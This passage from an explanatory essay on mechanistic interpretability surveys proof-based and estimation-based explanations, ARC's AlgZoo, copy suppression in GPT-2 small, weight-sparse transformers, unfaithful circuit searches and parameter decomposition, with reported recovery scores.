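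The proofs did distinguish better explanations from worse ones. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for models whose attention came close to depending on size alone. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, using the tightness of the bound to measure its accuracy and the length of the proof to measure its simplicity. But the models were right 99.9% of the time, and researchers who understood them well could guarantee an accuracy of only about 70% when their proofs relied on the whole explanation. A large language model has many more layers in which such errors could build up.

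### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates that assume the unexplained parts behave typically. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their project, has built its research programme around such estimates. ARC aims to find mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do and use them to detect and correct misalignment, according to *Returning to ARC*, a post by its executive director.

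In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) proposed that researchers aim, as an intermediate target, to estimate a model's loss without running it on any sample inputs. The estimate should be at least as accurate as one made by spending the same amount of computation on running the model. This is more demanding than recovering most of the loss in an ablation test. In scrubbing, the real network still performs most of the computation, including the parts nobody has explained. An estimate that runs no inputs depends entirely on the explanation, so it will be wrong if the explanation omits anything important.

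Such an estimate can take much less computation than sampling. For example, suppose a single neuron's input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron replaces negative inputs with zero. Its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, which takes one line to calculate. Estimating it to within about 0.001 by sampling takes roughly 340,000 samples.

A deep network is harder because the inputs to later layers are correlated and no longer quite normally distributed. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) solved the problem for wide networks with random weights. Their algorithm works layer by layer, tracking the activations' means and covariances and a series of corrections for departures from a normal distribution. They proved that, for networks of a fixed depth and for small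 enough errors, the best version of the algorithm needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithm beat sampling for amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

Its advantage grew as the events it was estimating became rarer. This matters for safety because sampling is nearly useless for very rare failures. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random samples have about a 0.1% chance of including one such input.

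But a random network has learned nothing, so it contains no algorithm to explain. The result shows that researchers can predict a network's average behaviour without running it when the weights have no special structure. Trained networks are harder, and ARC has made progress on them only on a tiny scale.

In January 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC presented them as hard test cases for any ambitious kind of interpretability, despite their small size. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, the largest model ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

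That number reflects both an exceptionally high standard and the difficulty of the models. The modular-addition network has far more parameters than anything in the collection, but researchers can explain it because its weights repeat one pattern at a few frequencies. A network without such a pattern can be hard to understand even if its weights would fit on a page.

### One attention head in GPT-2 small

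Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small has the most thorough explanation of any component in an ordinary language model. It is one of the two negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit, heads that lower the score of the right name for no obvious reason. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found a reason by studying the head on ordinary web text.

Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again, because words that have appeared once are likely to reappear. Head 10.7 then attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the score of "love" as the next word, which leaves more probability for "war". In the indirect-object task, the head lowers the score of the right name for the same reason: the model already predicts that name, and it appears earlier in the prompt. This looked like a mistake only because researchers had studied prompts where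 copying a name is correct.

The head's weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues calculated the effect of the head attending to each token in the vocabulary, and in 84.7% of cases the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most. They also calculated which tokens the head attends to when the model is predicting a given token, and that same token ranked first in 95.7% of cases.

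They then tested how much of the head's effect this explains across web text. They kept only two things:

- **Where the head reads from.** At each position, they kept what the head copied from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly as the next token. They replaced the rest with averages.
- **What the head writes.** For each of those tokens, they kept only the part of the output that lowers the token's own score.

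A score of 0% corresponds to replacing the head's direct effect on the output with its average, and 100% means the model's predictions are unchanged. The restricted head scored 76.9%, and 88.1% on the 1% of positions where removing the head mattered most.

This is high for an explanation that covers all text instead of one kind of prompt, but the test is fairly lenient. It restricts which tokens the head may read from, but uses the head's real attention to set how much it takes from each. McDougall and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't explain exactly when, or how strongly, the head suppresses a word. Many other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50% on parts of the test, although they have different functions.

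A stricter version recalculated the attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each token. In the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Nanda, who supervised the project, said that this lowered the score to 30–40%, and Shlegeris objected that he wouldn't call that a complete explanation. In the paper's appendix, the simplest version recovered 25%, and the score rose to 61% after the researchers let the head respond to related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and fitted two correction factors for every token in the vocabulary. As usual, the explanation became less specific as its score rose. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the fitted version contains around 100,000 numbers that nobody has explained.

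The result also depends on the measure. The restricted head recovered 82% when judged by its average effect on the loss, but only 45% when judged by the size of the change at each position, regardless of direction. The head makes predictions worse on almost as many tokens as it improves, so errors in the explanation can cancel in the average, as they did for the indirect-object circuit.

Researchers are more confident about this head's main function than about that of almost any other part of a language model. But after detailed work on this one head out of 144, their explanation is still well short of 99%.

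### Training models to be easier to explain

Researchers can train less tangled models if ordinary ones are too tangled to explain. In November 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* described models that OpenAI researchers had trained on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to few others.

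The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and searched for the smallest circuit that did each task well when they replaced everything outside it with average values. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a quotation closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another records which mark opened it. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. This explanation covers the whole circuit, unlike that of the indirect-object circuit, whose MLPs are unexplained.

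Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. This explanation predicts a mistake. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 that one bracket gives over ten. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation thus passed a test proposed in 2023 by a co-author of causal scrubbing, which judges explanations by whether people can use them to fool a model.

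Sparse models take 100–1,000 times as much computation to train as ordinary models of the same ability. The OpenAI team doesn't expect the method ever to produce a leading model, but hopes to reach the level of GPT-3. It also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations. Changing the sparse model's record of the quotation mark, then translating that change into the ordinary model's activations, made the ordinary model more likely to use the other mark. The result is promising but preliminary.

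### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models mostly had smaller circuits, as OpenAI had found, but the circuit search could produce circuits that the models don't use.

Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model should continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is", but continue the same sentence about Rita with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Nothing in the training data would have taught the model the nonsense rule, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things.

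A second test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. The prompts used in the search always named one male and one female character, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second character. Drori ran the search 100 times, and many of the successful runs found circuits that used this wrong rule. When both characters had the same gender, those circuits failed almost completely, while the model was right 81% of the time.

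Part of the problem was LayerNorm's rescaling, which enlarges whatever the search leaves in place, so a few nodes can look sufficient for a task that normally takes many. Freezing the scaling at its original values made the circuits much larger but didn't reliably correct the errors.

Drori replaced missing nodes with zeros, while OpenAI used average values, which may give more faithful circuits. Drori also blamed the search rather than the sparse models. That seems right, but it leaves open how much of the 16-fold reduction in circuit size would remain under a stricter search.

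Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". They counted a weight as interpretable if, on new text, restoring it only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%.

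| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that reliably holds |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but even in a model designed to be understood, about 85% of the nonzero weights didn't get a reliable rule. The share with reliable rules might be higher if the rules could refer to meaning and not only to nearby tokens. Even a reliable rule, though, describes only when a weight matters, so a full explanation would also have to cover what the weight computes.

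### Splitting up the weights of an ordinary model

Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for simple parts in a model that was not trained to be simple. It divides the model's weights, rather than its activations, into pieces that add up to the original weights. Lucius Bushnaq, one of its developers, had argued that autoencoder features might describe the data rather than the model's computation.

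The largest application so far is from April 2026. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices, plus a small remainder:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece c responds to one direction in its input (v_c) and writes one direction to its output (u_c). A second network estimates each piece's importance at each token as a number g_c between 0 and 1. Training favours pieces that are rarely important. It also requires the model's output to stay the same when each piece is multiplied by any number m_c between g_c and 1, so a piece with an importance of 0 can be fully or partly removed.

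This requirement is strict because it covers every combination of removals. Suppose one piece raises a word's score by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a search that removes everything at once could classify both as irrelevant. Parameter decomposition has to classify both as important, because removing only one changes the score by 3. Since nobody can test every combination, training uses random combinations along with ones that an adversary picks to do as much damage as possible. In the discussion under Drori's post, a researcher working on parameter decomposition recommended the same kind of adversary as a remedy for misleading circuits.

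The final decomposition had about 10,000 active pieces, and the model used an average of 205 of them at each token. The table shows how well the model performed without the small remainder. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| What runs | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
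| Unimportant pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with any importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with OpenAI's autoencoder raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced every weight matrix except those that convert tokens to and from activations, although in a far smaller model. If a loss of 7.5 nats counts as 0% recovered, the losses from 2.84 to 3.02 correspond to roughly 94–97% recovered. The 99% that Greenblatt asked for would require a loss of about 2.76.

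The adversary can still break the decomposition. With 20 steps to search for a damaging combination, it moved the model's predictions by 0.83 nats, and with 160 steps it moved them by 25 nats, which destroys the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every attack, because an adversary can exploit noise unrelated to the mechanism, but nobody has established how much resistance is enough.

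Some of the pieces help explain why descriptions of single attention heads fell short. In this model, pieces spread over several heads together attend to the previous token, and pieces with different functions share the same heads. One pair of pieces detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The team also understood the pieces well enough to change by hand how the model predicts emotions.

As with autoencoders, the scores in the table don't measure how well anyone understands the pieces. They depend on a second network that selects which pieces matter at each token, and a complete explanation would have to replace that network with an account of why those pieces matter. Parameter decomposition has recovered the known mechanisms of toy models. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues claim only to have found strong candidates for its mechanisms, and they note that even this claim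 assumes that a network of this kind has such mechanisms.
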